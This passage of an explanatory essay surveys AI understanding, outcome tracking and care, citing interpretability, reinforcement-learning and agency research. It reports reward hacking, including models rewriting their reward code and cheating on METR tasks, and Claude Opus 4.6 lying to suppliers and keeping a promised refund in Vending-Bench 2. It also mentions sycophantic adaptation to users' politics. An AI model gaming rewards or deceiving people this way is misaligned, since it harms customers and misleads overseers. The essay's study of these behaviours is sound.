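The next tier, state-of-the-world understanding, connects concepts into facts. For example, a model's weights can link the pattern for the bridge to one for San Francisco. The highest tier is principled understanding, in which a model has a general procedure instead of a long list of facts. The clearest example is a small network that researchers trained to add modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, so 55 + 71 = 126 wraps round to 13.

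The network first memorised the sums in its training set and did badly on others. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. The researchers had added a penalty for large weights, which favours a compact procedure over a long list of memorised answers. When they examined the network, they found that it treated numbers as angles on a circle. To add a and b, it gave each possible answer c a score roughly like this, added up over five values of k:

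cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

For the right answer, a + b − c is 0 or 113, so every cosine equals 1. With k = 1, the wrong answer 14 would score about 0.998, almost as high as the right answer, 13. With k = 40, it would score −0.61. Higher values of k separate neighbouring answers but also give high scores to some distant ones. Adding the cosines for several values of k leaves only the right answer with the top score.

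The network learned a procedure that works for sums that weren't in its training data, but it is less clear that it understood arithmetic. A clock also adds by turning through angles, and nobody thinks a clock understands anything. Unlike the clock, the network learned the principle through training instead of having it built in by a designer. But it can't explain the procedure or use it to work out the day of the week. Someone who thinks understanding requires such flexibility can accept everything the researchers found and still deny that the network understands arithmetic.

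Beckmann and Queloz similarly distinguish applying a principle learned in training from finding a new one during use. They write that language models have more difficulty with the second, and cite ARC, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. This is out of date for the original puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which runs the test, verified a score of 97.5% on them for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July.

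### A game board inside a network

A program that understands a changing situation also needs to keep its facts up to date. The best-known evidence that a language model can do this comes from Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. One player places black discs and the other places white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap one or more lines of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs change colour, so knowing who played on a square doesn't tell you who holds it now.

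The model nearly always produced legal moves, even in games that began with an opening the researchers had left out of its training. That opening accounts for about a quarter of all possible games. To find out how the model did this, the researchers trained probes to read the state of each square from its internal vectors. Linear probes, which only add up weighted numbers, did badly at detecting black and white discs. More complex probes did much better, with error rates as low as 1.7%. But a complex probe might itself compute the board from traces of the moves.

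A second team tried linear probes again, this time looking for "mine" (the discs of the player about to move) and "yours" (the opponent's). These probes were almost perfect, so the model apparently stored the board from the point of view of the player about to move. Getting from "mine" to "black" also requires knowing whose turn it is, and a linear probe can't combine the two because it only adds weighted numbers.

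Both teams also changed the model's internal representation of a disc, for example from black to white. The model then chose moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. So it was using its representation of the board to choose moves, not only continuing familiar sequences. An n-gram table, which counts how often one string of moves follows another, has no representation of the board to change.

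Beckmann and Queloz are cautious about how much this shows. Othello is simpler than most situations because it has few squares, fixed rules and no hidden information. The model also seemed to rely less on its internal representation of the board near the end of a game, when shortcuts may work. Other researchers found that the model used many local rules, including one that updates certain squares only when a player moves to A4 and particular neighbouring squares are occupied.

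### Good directions from an incoherent map

Keyon Vafa and colleagues showed in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) that a network can predict well without a coherent picture of the world. They trained networks on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Given a starting point, a destination and the turns so far, the networks chose a legal next turn almost every time.

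The researchers then tested whether the networks kept track of where the taxi was. If two routes lead to the same junction and have the same destination, the same continuations should be possible after both, but if they lead to different junctions, the possible continuations should differ. The networks often failed these tests. When the researchers reconstructed a street map from the networks' routes, it contained streets that don't exist, including some with physically impossible directions and some that would have to pass over other streets.

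This affected how well the networks handled unexpected detours. When the researchers forced a detour at about one turn in a hundred, a network trained on shortest routes completed about two thirds of its journeys, down from almost all. A person who knows Manhattan also has an imperfect map, but can usually get round a closed street. The high score on ordinary journeys had hidden this weakness, just as the usual score on car-wash questions hid needless precautions.

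Vafa and colleagues also tested two Othello networks. The one trained on random legal games did well, while the one trained on championship games did badly, although nearly all of its moves were legal. This is a problem for Beckmann and Queloz, who report that a network trained on championship games takes account of distant squares when it chooses a move, and see this as a sign that it grasps the board as a whole. Its sensitivity to distant squares may instead reflect which moves experts tend to play in certain positions.

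The two sets of results are compatible. Editing Othello-GPT's representation of the board shows that the model uses it at least some of the time, and the taxi tests show that accurate predictions don't guarantee a coherent representation. Beckmann and Queloz describe language models as a "motley mix" of good and bad mechanisms that operate in parallel. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates that the answer is near 92 and separately works out that it ends in 5, which together give 95. Researchers also found a mechanism that tracks whether an argument is valid, but mechanisms that respond to the argument's content can outweigh it. A model is therefore more likely to reject a valid argument if its conclusion is absurd, such as "some apples are institutions".

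Because of this mixture, finding one good mechanism in a model doesn't show that the model will use it next time. The mixture also makes it hard to say whether the model as a whole understands. A language model might calculate one sum, recall another from memory and guess a third, and all three answers could look the same to the person who asked.

### Disagreements about facts and about a word

In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2023), the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell and the complexity scientist David Krakauer cite a 2022 survey of 480 researchers who work on language and computers. Asked whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense, 51% said yes and 49% said no. These experts had access to the same results, so a lack of evidence probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement.

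Part of this question is factual. Bender and Koller expected a system trained only on text to fail when someone needed help with a bear, and Dreyfus expected machines without bodies to fail at speech. Both predictions were testable, and both turned out to be too pessimistic. Whether a network has separate internal states for two kinds of bat, or can find a way around a closed street, is also a factual question. Enthusiasts who expect a coherent map behind every good prediction can be wrong about such facts, just as sceptics can.

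Other disagreements would remain even if everyone knew exactly how a model worked and what it would do. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could watch a chatbot teach someone biology and still hold that its words have no literal meaning. Searle could examine every weight and still deny that the system understands. A philosopher who accepts the tiers could agree with all three about each calculation and still call it understanding. They disagree about what "meaning" and "understanding" require. The dispute with Searle is also about whether the right computation is enough to produce a mind.

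The choice of word still matters in practice because it affects what people expect. Passengers assume that a taxi driver who gives excellent directions could also get round a closed street, and with people that is usually a safe assumption. Mitchell and Krakauer warn that tests designed for people may not support the same conclusions about language models. They describe BERT, an early Google language model, which scored close to people on a test of understanding arguments. It had learned to rely on cue words such as "not", and when researchers removed the pattern that made these words useful, it did no better than guessing. Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that there may be different kinds of understanding, suited to different problems, and that researchers should work out what each kind can and can't do.

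## Do AI systems track what their actions bring about?

MYCIN, the medical program, recommended a drug for McCarthy's cholera patient but would never have checked whether the patient improved. Other rule-based systems do take the results of their actions into account. A thermostat follows a fixed rule, and the warmth it produces affects what it does next. A symbolic planner, such as the one that controlled the robot Shakey, predicts the results of its actions before it chooses one. AlexNet, a neural network whose success in 2012 helped start the current wave of AI, does neither. It sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, and if it labels a panda a bear, the consequences of the mistake don't affect what it does next.

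Tracking outcomes depends on whether a system receives or predicts the results of its actions, and whether those results can change what it does.

### Learning from answers and learning from rewards

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that the way engineers train a network can determine whether it is an agent. AlexNet learned by supervised learning. For each picture, the training procedure compared the network's output with the correct label and adjusted the weights to bring the two closer. The output had no effect on which picture came next.

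In reinforcement learning, the system receives a reward instead of the correct answer, and its actions affect the situation it faces next. Butlin's example is DQN, a network that learned to play Atari video games about as well as people. It received the screen's pixels and the changes in the score, but nobody told it which joystick movement was right. Sometimes the right movement earns no points itself but takes the player to a place where it can earn them.

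DQN used a method called Q-learning, which can give such a movement credit for what follows. Q(s, a) is the system's estimate of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in state s. After each action, the system calculates an error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward the system just received, s′ is the new state, a′ is the best action in that state, and γ is a number, usually just below 1, that discounts later rewards. The system then adds a fraction of the error to its old estimate.

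Suppose a refund agent earns a reward of 10 for closing a case correctly, but must first ask for a photograph, which earns no reward. All estimates start at 0, the fraction is 0.1 and γ is 0.9. In the first case, asking for the photograph produces no error, so its value stays at 0. Closing the case produces an error of 10, so the value of closing rises to 1. In the second case, asking leads to a state with a value of 1, so the error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and the value of asking rises to 0.09. Over many cases, the value of asking approaches 9, so the agent learns to ask for photographs because doing so leads to a later reward.

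Butlin calls such behaviour instrumental, and thinks an earlier theory of agency left it out. The philosopher Fred Dretske held that a bird acts when it has learned to peck at red pellets, because learning connected an internal sign of red pellets to the pecking. But AlexNet meets the same conditions, with pictures of pandas in place of pellets, and it doesn't pursue any goal. Butlin therefore adds that the learning process must be sensitive to how outputs affect later inputs, and must promote good results over a series of actions.

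This definition excludes thermostats, which don't learn, and planners that get their model of the world from a programmer. It also excludes language models trained only to predict text, because their predictions during training don't affect the text they're given next. Developers now usually train language models further with rewards, so the definition may include many of the models people use.

If engineers used supervised learning to train a second network to copy every move of a game-playing system like DQN, the two would behave identically. Butlin says that only the original would be an agent, because only its learning was sensitive to what its moves led to. He thinks the original would remain an agent after engineers froze its weights. Under a theory that considered only reasoning at the moment of action, it would be hard to distinguish DQN from AlexNet, since neither does much reasoning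 when it acts.

Butlin's test for agency doesn't test whether a system tracks outcomes, because this history explains how the system came to act as it does, but not whether it will change when the outcome changes. If a new version of the game deducted points for a move that used to earn them, the frozen original and its copy would both keep making the move. A planner that Butlin doesn't count as an agent would stop as soon as someone corrected its model.

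In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin singles out systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead, arguing that they may reasonably count as acting for reasons. In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), Chai and Railton list several capacities that come in degrees instead of drawing a single dividing line. One is noticing that an outcome differs from what the system expected and revising the expectation. They count a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and responds to dust as a limited kind of agent, but note that people don't usually count image classifiers as agents.

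### Would it act differently if its actions had other effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy, or way of choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues explain the idea with the example of Mr Jones, who waters his lawn because it makes the grass green. If someone replaced the grass with a kind that needs less water, he would water it less. The effect on the grass is therefore part of why he waters it.

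A thermostat is a harder case. Suppose an electrician connects its "heat" wire to an air conditioner. The room gets colder, and the thermostat keeps sending the heat signal. It responds to the temperature but doesn't change its rule to suit the signal's new effect. But if we count the engineer who designed the thermostat as part of the system, the system might count as tracking its effects, since an engineer who knew about the wiring would have reversed the rule.

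Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that whether a system counts as an agent always depends on where we decide the system ends, what we count as the source of an action, which goals we consider meaningful, and which changes we count as adaptation. The choice of goals matters because even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C fits the description "has the goal of setting the room to 20°C". *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) makes a more specific objection to Kenton and colleagues' method. Researchers can draw essentially the same causal model with or without separate variables for the policy, but the method finds an agent in only one of the two versions.

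These objections make it hard to settle whether a thermostat is an agent, but we can still compare systems by measuring how quickly and how well each adjusts to a particular change in its circumstances. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a species may take many generations to grow warmer fur, while a person who feels cold can put on a coat.

### Making the outcome worthless

Psychologists test for this kind of adjustment with a method called outcome devaluation. A rat first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then take the rat away from the lever and make the food unattractive, for example by giving the rat a taste aversion to it. Finally, they return the rat to the lever and see whether it still presses. They deliver no food during this test, because a rat that tasted the food again after pressing might simply learn from the new result.

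A rat that presses the lever less is combining its knowledge of what the lever produces with how much it now values the food, so psychologists call its action goal-directed. If the rat presses as much as before, they usually call the action a habit, because the lever triggers it however much the rat values the food.

Suppose a machine has chosen many times between two buttons, and has stored a value of 10 for the left one and 6 for the right. The reward for the left button now falls to 0. A simple learner updates the value of its chosen button after each try:

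new value = old value + 0.1 × (reward − old value)

When the reward is 0, each press of the left button lowers the learner's value for it by 10%. That value falls from 10 to 9, 8.1, 7.29, 6.56 and then 5.90, so the learner presses left five more times before it switches to right. A planner told about the change compares 0 for left with 6 for right and switches at once. A fixed rule to press left never switches.

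The strict version of the test hides the new results, as the psychologists do by withholding food. This changes what the learner does:

| System | If it sees the new rewards | If the rewards are hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule: "press left" | Never switches | Never switches |
| Learner with a rate of 0.1 | Switches after five more tries | Keeps pressing left |
| Planner told of the change | Switches at once | Switches at once |

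A higher learning rate would make the learner switch sooner. At a rate of 0.5, one press with no reward lowers the value to 5, so the learner switches immediately. But it would also switch if the left button usually gave a reward of 10 and happened to give none that time. At a rate of 0.01, it would rarely make that mistake, but it would need 51 presses to respond to a real change.

The planner's advantage depends on accurate information about the rewards. If it has no information about the change, it presses left like the others, and if it receives a false report of a change, it gives up a good reward. The planner also doesn't need to be a neural network, since a few lines of ordinary code can look up the current reward for each button and choose the button with the larger reward.

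*Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) explains that researchers often treat habits as the simple learner's method and goal-directed action as planning with a model. Some now dispute that view of habits and think they develop through repetition, regardless of reward.

Failing the test can also have more than one cause. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes an experiment in which patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder more often kept responding for outcomes they knew were worthless. Their habits may have been too strong, but they also knew less about which response earned which outcome, so their goal-directed control may instead have been too weak. Similarly, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that an AI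 agent with a goal may still fail consistently because it lacks an ability.

### Where a language model keeps its results

A language model's weights normally don't change after release, but the model can still respond to the results of its actions through the in-context learning described earlier. If it tries to send a refund and the bank's software returns "account closed", that message is added to the context window, the text from which the model produces its next action.

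A new task normally starts with an empty context, so the bank's message is gone. Many agents therefore keep a memory file, which they write to during one task and read at the start of the next. These agents can benefit from an earlier mistake only if they recorded it in the file.

Results can also change the weights if developers continue training. Schulz and Scheuber note that developers now train language models on multi-step tasks in software environments, with a reward that depends on how the whole attempt turned out. For example, a model might edit several files and receive a reward only if the finished program passes its tests. DQN learned in a similar way.

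### Do models use the rewards they read?

A language model can often improve at a task if its prompt includes its earlier attempts and their scores. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) describes this as reinforcement learning inside the context window. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, tested whether the scores cause the improvement.

Researchers had a model, Qwen-3.5-9B, write programs to solve problems. Each program received a score between 0 and 1 for the share of tests it passed, and both the program and its score could appear in the prompt for later attempts. In other runs, they reversed the scores so that the best programs appeared to be the worst, replaced them with random numbers, or removed them. The model improved in every case. It did slightly worse with reversed scores than with true ones, while random scores made no clear difference. Results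 were similar on simulated science tasks that took many steps.

Kwon and colleagues then gave six models the same five earlier attempts at each coding problem and changed only the scores, which were true, random or reversed. In 213 of the 360 combinations of model and problem, the model did no better with the attempts and their true scores than with no attempts. In another 133, the attempts with true scores helped, but they worked no better than attempts with at least one of the other two kinds of scores. True scores beat both in only 14 combinations. This count probably understates the effect of the scores, because the 133 include ties. If a model solves a problem perfectly whatever scores it sees, the comparison can't show whether it used them.

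A separate measurement, of how often a model repeated earlier programs, gives more direct evidence of what the models were doing. Qwen-3.5-9B reproduced one of ten earlier programs in 16.3% of its answers when it hadn't seen them, and in 34.3% when it had. Seeing the programs without scores raised its rate of reproducing the worst one from 0.7% to 3.1%, and the best one from 1.1% to 1.8%. Adding true scores lowered the rate for the worst to 2.5% and raised the rate for the best to 3.0%, but the model was still more likely to write the worst program when it had seen it than when it hadn't.

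These were small and mid-sized models, and a bare score such as 0.2 is poor feedback because it doesn't identify what went wrong, as a message like "account closed" does. The experiments therefore give little reason to think that agents ignore informative results, but they suggest that a long record of failures can do harm.

Larger models can also adjust slowly if the prompt has told them what to expect. In *Prompt carefully! ChatGPT displays rule-based insensitivity to contingencies*, Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt (2026) had four models play rock-paper-scissors and choose one of two opponents, Sam or Alex, in each round. For 40 rounds, the models had a 70% chance of winning if they chose the weaker opponent, for instance Sam. The researchers then swapped the two opponents' odds for another 40 rounds.

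When the prompt included a statement such as "Sam is not very good at this game," all four models responded too little to the swap. GPT 5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast responded least, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash adjusted better. So a language model can behave somewhat like a rule-based system when its prompt contains a rule. People also tend to stick to a rule they have been given after it stops working.

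### A devaluation test for language models

The rock-paper-scissors game isn't a devaluation test, because winning was still worth as much as before and the models could see the new results. Schulz and Scheuber have designed a proper devaluation test but haven't run it, and nobody else appears to have published one for a language-model agent.

In one experimental design, an agent learns through rewards to give certain responses to certain cues. One copy gets brief training and an identical copy gets much more. The researchers then make one outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent, and test both copies without feedback. If only the heavily trained copy keeps responding, that would suggest repetition had created a habit.

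However, a language model might produce the pattern expected of a habit because its training text describes it. Schulz and Scheuber would therefore also test a copy that reads a description of the training but doesn't go through it. If that copy behaves the same way, the experiment can't distinguish a habit from an imitation of one. They would also look inside the trained network for a connection that links the cue directly to the response, and switch it off. If the agent then stopped responding for the worthless outcome, this would be better evidence of a habit, because it would be reading the same text as before.

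Some evidence already suggests that language models can pass easier tests. Schulz and Scheuber cite a study in which GPT-3, a language model from 2020, played a text game, and its choices showed signs of planning based on a model of which actions led to which outcomes. The study doesn't show whether heavy reward training would make a newer language model less flexible.

### What earlier control leaves behind

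Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, tested how rewards in training affect later learning. The experiment borrowed its design from a 1967 study of dogs. One dog in each pair could end its electric shocks by pressing a panel, while its partner received the same shocks but couldn't stop them. Most of the partners later failed to escape shocks they could have avoided by jumping over a low barrier.

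Schulz replaced the dogs with identical copies of a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, and the shocks with rewards in a button game. One copy usually received a reward for answering "B, then A". The other copy received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. After 64 rounds of training, Schulz kept only each copy's weights and trained both copies on a new task.

The copies with control learned the new task faster in all eight pairs. Their expected reward, after costs, rose by an average of 4.0 percentage points more than their twins' did. Both groups eventually reached about the same level. Other copies, which had no reward training, learned about as fast as the twins without control. So control seems to have helped, while the lack of it did little harm, unlike in the dogs.

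Control had also led the copies to practise different answers, so Schulz ran a second experiment in which both copies trained on the same prepared answers and received the same number of rewards. For one copy, the rewards always followed "B, then A", and for the other they followed answers at random. The first copy learned a new task faster in all 16 pairs, and its probability of a correct answer was 8.7 percentage points higher.

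The word "control" can mislead here, because the copies in the second experiment didn't choose their answers. Only one received a consistent signal, and Schulz leaves open whether any training that pushes the answers in one direction would have the same effect. The models were small, he trained only part of their weights, and the tasks were simple games. Still, the link between actions and rewards changed the weights in a way that the models' current answers didn't reveal. On two of the four targets in the first experiment, for example, the copies that learned faster had started behind.

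### Must a capable agent contain a model of its world?

The planner in the button example could switch at once because it had a model of which button led to which reward. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned such a model, even if nobody built one into it.

The theorem assumes that the agent can see the complete state of its environment, and that the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action, possibly with some randomness. It also assumes that the agent can be given many different goals, including ones that take several steps, and that its performance on them is never more than a certain amount worse than the best possible. If all this holds, the agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct how the environment works.

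A simplified example shows how an agent's choices can reveal its model of the environment. A machine works 70% of the time, and an agent will press its button ten times. Before the agent starts, we ask it to commit to one of two goals: the machine works at most six times, or it works more than six times. The second has a probability of 0.65, so a good agent chooses it. If the dividing line is seven instead, "at most seven" has a probability of 0.62, so a good agent chooses that. We can infer from this switch that the agent acts as if the machine works about 70% of the time. More presses would give a more precise estimate, and similar choices about other actions would reveal the rest of the model.

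The theorem shows that the information is present in the agent's policy as a whole, not that the agent contains something like a map that it consults before acting. An enormous table of good responses to every goal would contain the same information. The theorem doesn't apply to a thermostat, which has one goal, or to the taxi networks described earlier, which had trouble with detours and so didn't perform well over the required range.

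Few practical agents can see everything that matters. A refund agent, for example, can't see whether the customer still has the kettle. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment, and shows that a less general agent can already contain enough information for a model of it. Such a model helps an agent predict what its actions will bring about, but doesn't ensure that the agent is pursuing the outcome people want.

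### Tracking the score instead of the outcome

Most rewards are proxies, measured quantities that stand in for the outcome people want. The shop wants satisfied customers, but it rewards its refund agent whenever a decision leads to no complaint. The agent could reduce complaints by treating people fairly, by refunding everyone, or by sending customers to a complaint form that doesn't work. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system gets a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose.

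An agent that tracks outcomes well may be more likely to find such methods. If the complaint form starts working again, a capable agent will detect that its scores have fallen and try something else. It would pass a devaluation test for the score, because it would stop doing things that no longer raised it. To find out whether it also tracks customer satisfaction, we would have to create a case where satisfaction and the score diverge, and see which one it pursues. MacDermott and colleagues make a similar point about a language model that adapts its answers to the user's politics. Its goal might be to please the user or to get more reward, and we could tell which only by changing the situation so that the two goals call for different answers.

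Schulz and Scheuber describe a safety study in which researchers trained models on a series of tasks that let the models earn the reward without doing the work. In rare but measurable cases, the models later rewrote a mock-up of the code that calculated their reward.

Reward hacking can also distort tests of a model's abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result depended on how it scored cheating. If a model passes a long task by exploiting a fault in the scoring, counting the attempt as a success overstates its ability at the intended work, but counting it as a failure may understate what the model could have done without cheating.

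### Running a shop

Running a business is a useful test of outcome tracking because its results arrive over weeks and affect later decisions. In 2025 Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, in a trial called Project Vend. The model chose products, set prices and talked to customers, while people stocked the shelves.

The model lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. When an employee asked why it gave discounts to Anthropic staff, who were nearly all of its customers, it agreed that this was a problem and said it would stop, but within days it was offering discounts again. The model could recognise a bad result when someone pointed it out, but this didn't reliably change what it did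 later.

In a second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave them better tools for keeping records, and the shop largely stopped losing money. A few explicit rules also helped these neural networks keep track of their results. For example, the models had to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Anthropic thought making them follow set procedures like this may have been the most useful change.

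Simulations can run for longer and put no real customers at risk. Andon Labs, which worked with Anthropic on the shop, also runs Vending-Bench 2, in which a model manages a simulated vending-machine business for a year. The model is told to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 made more money than any model Andon Labs had tested until then and, unlike the model in the office shop, pursued its goal for the whole year. But it also lied to suppliers, and when a simulated customer asked for a refund on an expired item, it promised to pay and then kept the money, reasoning that every dollar counted.

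## Is tracking an outcome the same as caring about it?

An agent that stops contacting the courier once the customer has bought a kettle elsewhere is tracking the outcome well, but most people would hesitate to say it cares whether she has one. In *Understanding Natural Language* (1979), the philosopher John Haugeland complained that computers "don't give a damn". He thought this would limit what they could do, because a machine that cares about nothing can't properly follow what people say.

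### The rat in the trouser leg

Haugeland had a friend who kept a white rat, which usually followed her around campus. One day a dog frightened it, and it ran so far up the leg of her jeans that any movement might have crushed it. She sheepishly lowered her jeans and pulled out the rat, to applause from passers-by.

*The Prospects for AI*, a set of Lancaster University course notes that quotes the story, explains how Haugeland used it. People find the story funny mainly because the woman was embarrassed. Someone translating it into German has to choose between several words for "sheepish", some suggesting that she is simple or stupid and another that she is bashful. Haugeland thought a translator could choose correctly only by appreciating the embarrassment, which requires having a sense of self that matters to them and that an awkward moment can damage.

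Some sentences can be understood without this. Anyone who knows about raincoats can work out what was wet in "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet". But Haugeland retells a fable by Aesop in which a snake kills a farmer's son, the farmer cuts off the snake's tail, and the snake bites the farm's animals. The farmer then brings the snake a present and proposes that they are even. The snake refuses, because the farmer can never forget his son, nor the snake its tail. A reader who only counted injuries might side with the farmer.

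These examples suggest an argument with three premises:

1. To understand many ordinary stories, one has to see what is at stake for someone in them.
2. Only a being with something at stake in its own life can see this.
3. Computers have nothing at stake.

It follows that computers can't understand many ordinary stories. Haugeland expected people to reply that jokes and fables are special cases that AI researchers could leave until later. He suspected that everyday language is just as demanding. For example, a customer whose parcel came late might write that her daughter's birthday "was lovely without it", and a shop that filed the message under praise would have misread it.

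The second premise is the weakest, because it depends on what "see" means. If "see" means giving the right answer, the premise implies that machines will choose the wrong German word. But language models can usually translate such a story well and explain why it is funny, probably because their training text contains many descriptions of embarrassment by people who have felt it. The blog The Universe of Discourse (2026) similarly reports that Claude does at least one of the things Haugeland wanted from AI in 1985.

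If "see" means feeling the force of what is at stake, the premise is almost true by definition, but a machine's failure to see might never affect its answers. *Haugeland's understanding* (2025) defends something like this stronger reading. It argues that care and the capacity to take responsibility make understanding possible, and criticises "additive" theories, which treat care as an extra ingredient. On this view, neither the difficulty of translating "sheepish" nor a perfect translation by a machine is evidence for or against Haugeland.

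A reader without children can understand the farmer's grief. Haugeland could fairly reply that she has lost other things, so she has stakes of her own to draw on. But he would then be conceding that people understand a good deal about losses they have never had, partly through other people's descriptions. We need experiments to find out how much a system with no stakes at all can understand from descriptions.

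### Smith's reckoning and judgement

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith built a wider theory around the same complaint. He called what computers do "reckoning", an old word for calculation, by which he meant manipulating representations without understanding what they are about. He contrasted this with judgement. Smith disagreed with Thomas Hobbes, who wrote in 1651 that "Reasoning is but reckoning", which Haugeland describes as the earliest expression of the view that thought is computation.

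drossbucket's *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again*, a blog review, quotes his main definitions. A system with judgement takes objects to be objects, knows the difference between appearance and reality, and "defers" to the world. Deferring means accepting that when a description and the world disagree, the description has to change.

Smith thought that taking objects to be objects was one of the main achievements of intelligence. People divide the world into objects in ways that suit their projects. Smith called this "registering" the world. For example, the number of islands in a group depends on whether every rock above the water counts as an island, and physical facts alone don't determine that.

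A rule-based system starts after this work is done. The programmer of the refund rules had already divided the world into items, customers and deliveries, and the program only manipulated the labels. Smith thought such programs mostly failed because the world isn't already divided into neat units. He gave neural networks more credit because they start from something like raw pixels and find objects through weak correlations between huge numbers of variables. He thought their success showed that they capture some of the world's complexity.

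Smith still denied that neural networks have judgement. A network can label a photograph "cat", but whether the label is right matters only to the people who use it. Melanie Mitchell's *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* quotes his requirement that for a system to register an object, there must be right and wrong for the system, and "that difference must matter, to it". Smith wrote this before chatbots became popular, but Mitchell thinks it applies to them too. She thinks language models rely entirely on people to register the world, because the models receive the results as text.

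Smith illustrates the requirement with a USB stick. A user tells a computer to copy a file to the stick in the drive, but a trickster swaps the stick just before the computer obeys, so the computer copies the file to the wrong one. Smith objects that the computer has no way to distinguish the particular stick the user meant from whatever is in the drive. He isn't objecting to the mistake itself, since the trick might fool a person too.

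A programmer could make the computer record the stick's serial number and refuse to write to any other stick. This one explicit rule would catch many swaps. Smith could answer that only the programmer cared which stick it was. This reply shows that his idea of judgement combines two requirements. First, the system must check its descriptions against the world and correct them, which engineers can build and test. An agent does some of this when it reads "account closed" and stops assuming that the refund went through. Second, the result must matter to the system, which brings back Haugeland's complaint.

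drossbucket finds it hard to tell when Smith is describing a specific mechanism and when he is leaving room for a future theory. This is a problem for anyone who wants to apply the distinction. Smith also used "judgement" in its everyday sense, for the wisdom that people lack when they don't fully consider the consequences of what they do. He called it the standard to which human thinking should aspire, so people often fall short of it as well. Showing that a machine lacks judgement in this sense doesn't show that it decides worse than most people.

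### Winograd on care

The computer scientist Terry Winograd wrote one of the best-known rule-based programs, which could discuss a simulated table of toy blocks. In 1986 he and Fernando Flores published a critique of such AI. In a 2024 essay for Boston Review, the writer Evgeny Morozov recalls that Winograd compared rule-based expert systems to a bureaucracy. Morozov thinks language models are more like a market, which is flexible but can misjudge a fast-changing situation.

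Morozov still thinks something is missing when we ask a machine to find new uses and meanings in things. He compares this to giving it a Rorschach test, in which people say what they see in an inkblot. The machine can answer, but he thinks its answers are hollow because nobody has socialised it in a way that would give the exercise meaning.

Winograd replied to Morozov in a 2024 essay, *Machines of Caring Grace*, which quotes Haugeland's remark that computers don't give a damn. This complaint no longer depends on rules, so it applies to neural networks as well. In his slides for a talk, *What's up with AI*, Winograd (2025) lists ten things that might distinguish people from computers, including consciousness, understanding and desire, and then adds "Care". He quotes B. Scot Rousse and David Spivak, who write that caring is something we do, not something we have, like values on a list. Raising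 a child, for example, is a project with no definite best solution, which parents keep working out as they go.

This identifies a real difference between caring and maximising a score. Parents often change what they are aiming for as they learn who their child is. The model that ran the simulated vending-machine business withheld a customer's refund to maximise its bank balance. But a system could also revise its aims as it learned more, and researchers could test whether it did. Winograd's slides don't give a reason to think that no machine could care. Some philosophers and biologists think that what it takes to stay alive provides such a reason.

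### Does anything matter to a system that can't die?

Unlike a stone, which lasts until something destroys it, an organism must keep taking in matter and energy to replace what it loses, or it dies. In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that this need gives even simple organisms a concern of their own, which is to go on existing.

Evan Thompson developed the idea in *Mind in Life* (2007), using the example of bacteria that swim towards sugar. Sugar's chemical structure doesn't depend on the organism, but sugar is food only for an organism that can use it to stay alive. Thompson concludes that things become significant through the needs of living beings. A machine built to swim towards sugar could make the same movements, but on this view the sugar would mean nothing to it.

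In *Naturalizing Relevance Realization* (2024), Johannes Jaeger and colleagues apply this to the problem of telling which facts matter. They argue that an algorithm works in a "small world", where someone has already defined the problem. An organism has to find out what its problems are, and they think it can do this because it must keep itself alive.

The argument is more convincing about concern than about relevance. A bacterium's life is as precarious as a person's, but a bacterium can't work out that a car has to be at the car wash. Language models often can, although they don't have to do anything to survive. Jaeger and colleagues could reply that the models get their sense of relevance from the people who wrote the training text. They probably do, but they can still use it to pick out the fact that decides the answer.

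Even concern may be less closely tied to survival than Jonas thought. In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin considers the claim that only living, self-maintaining systems have the interests that good and bad feelings require. He replies that animals also have such feelings about external events they don't need for their own survival, such as reproduction. A non-living system could copy the internal processes behind these feelings, and if conscious experience depends on internal features, as Butlin assumes, it could have the feelings too. Thompson thinks experience depends on the living body as a whole. Someone who agrees with him would probably reject Butlin's argument, and nobody has shown which view is right.

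### Machines that look after themselves

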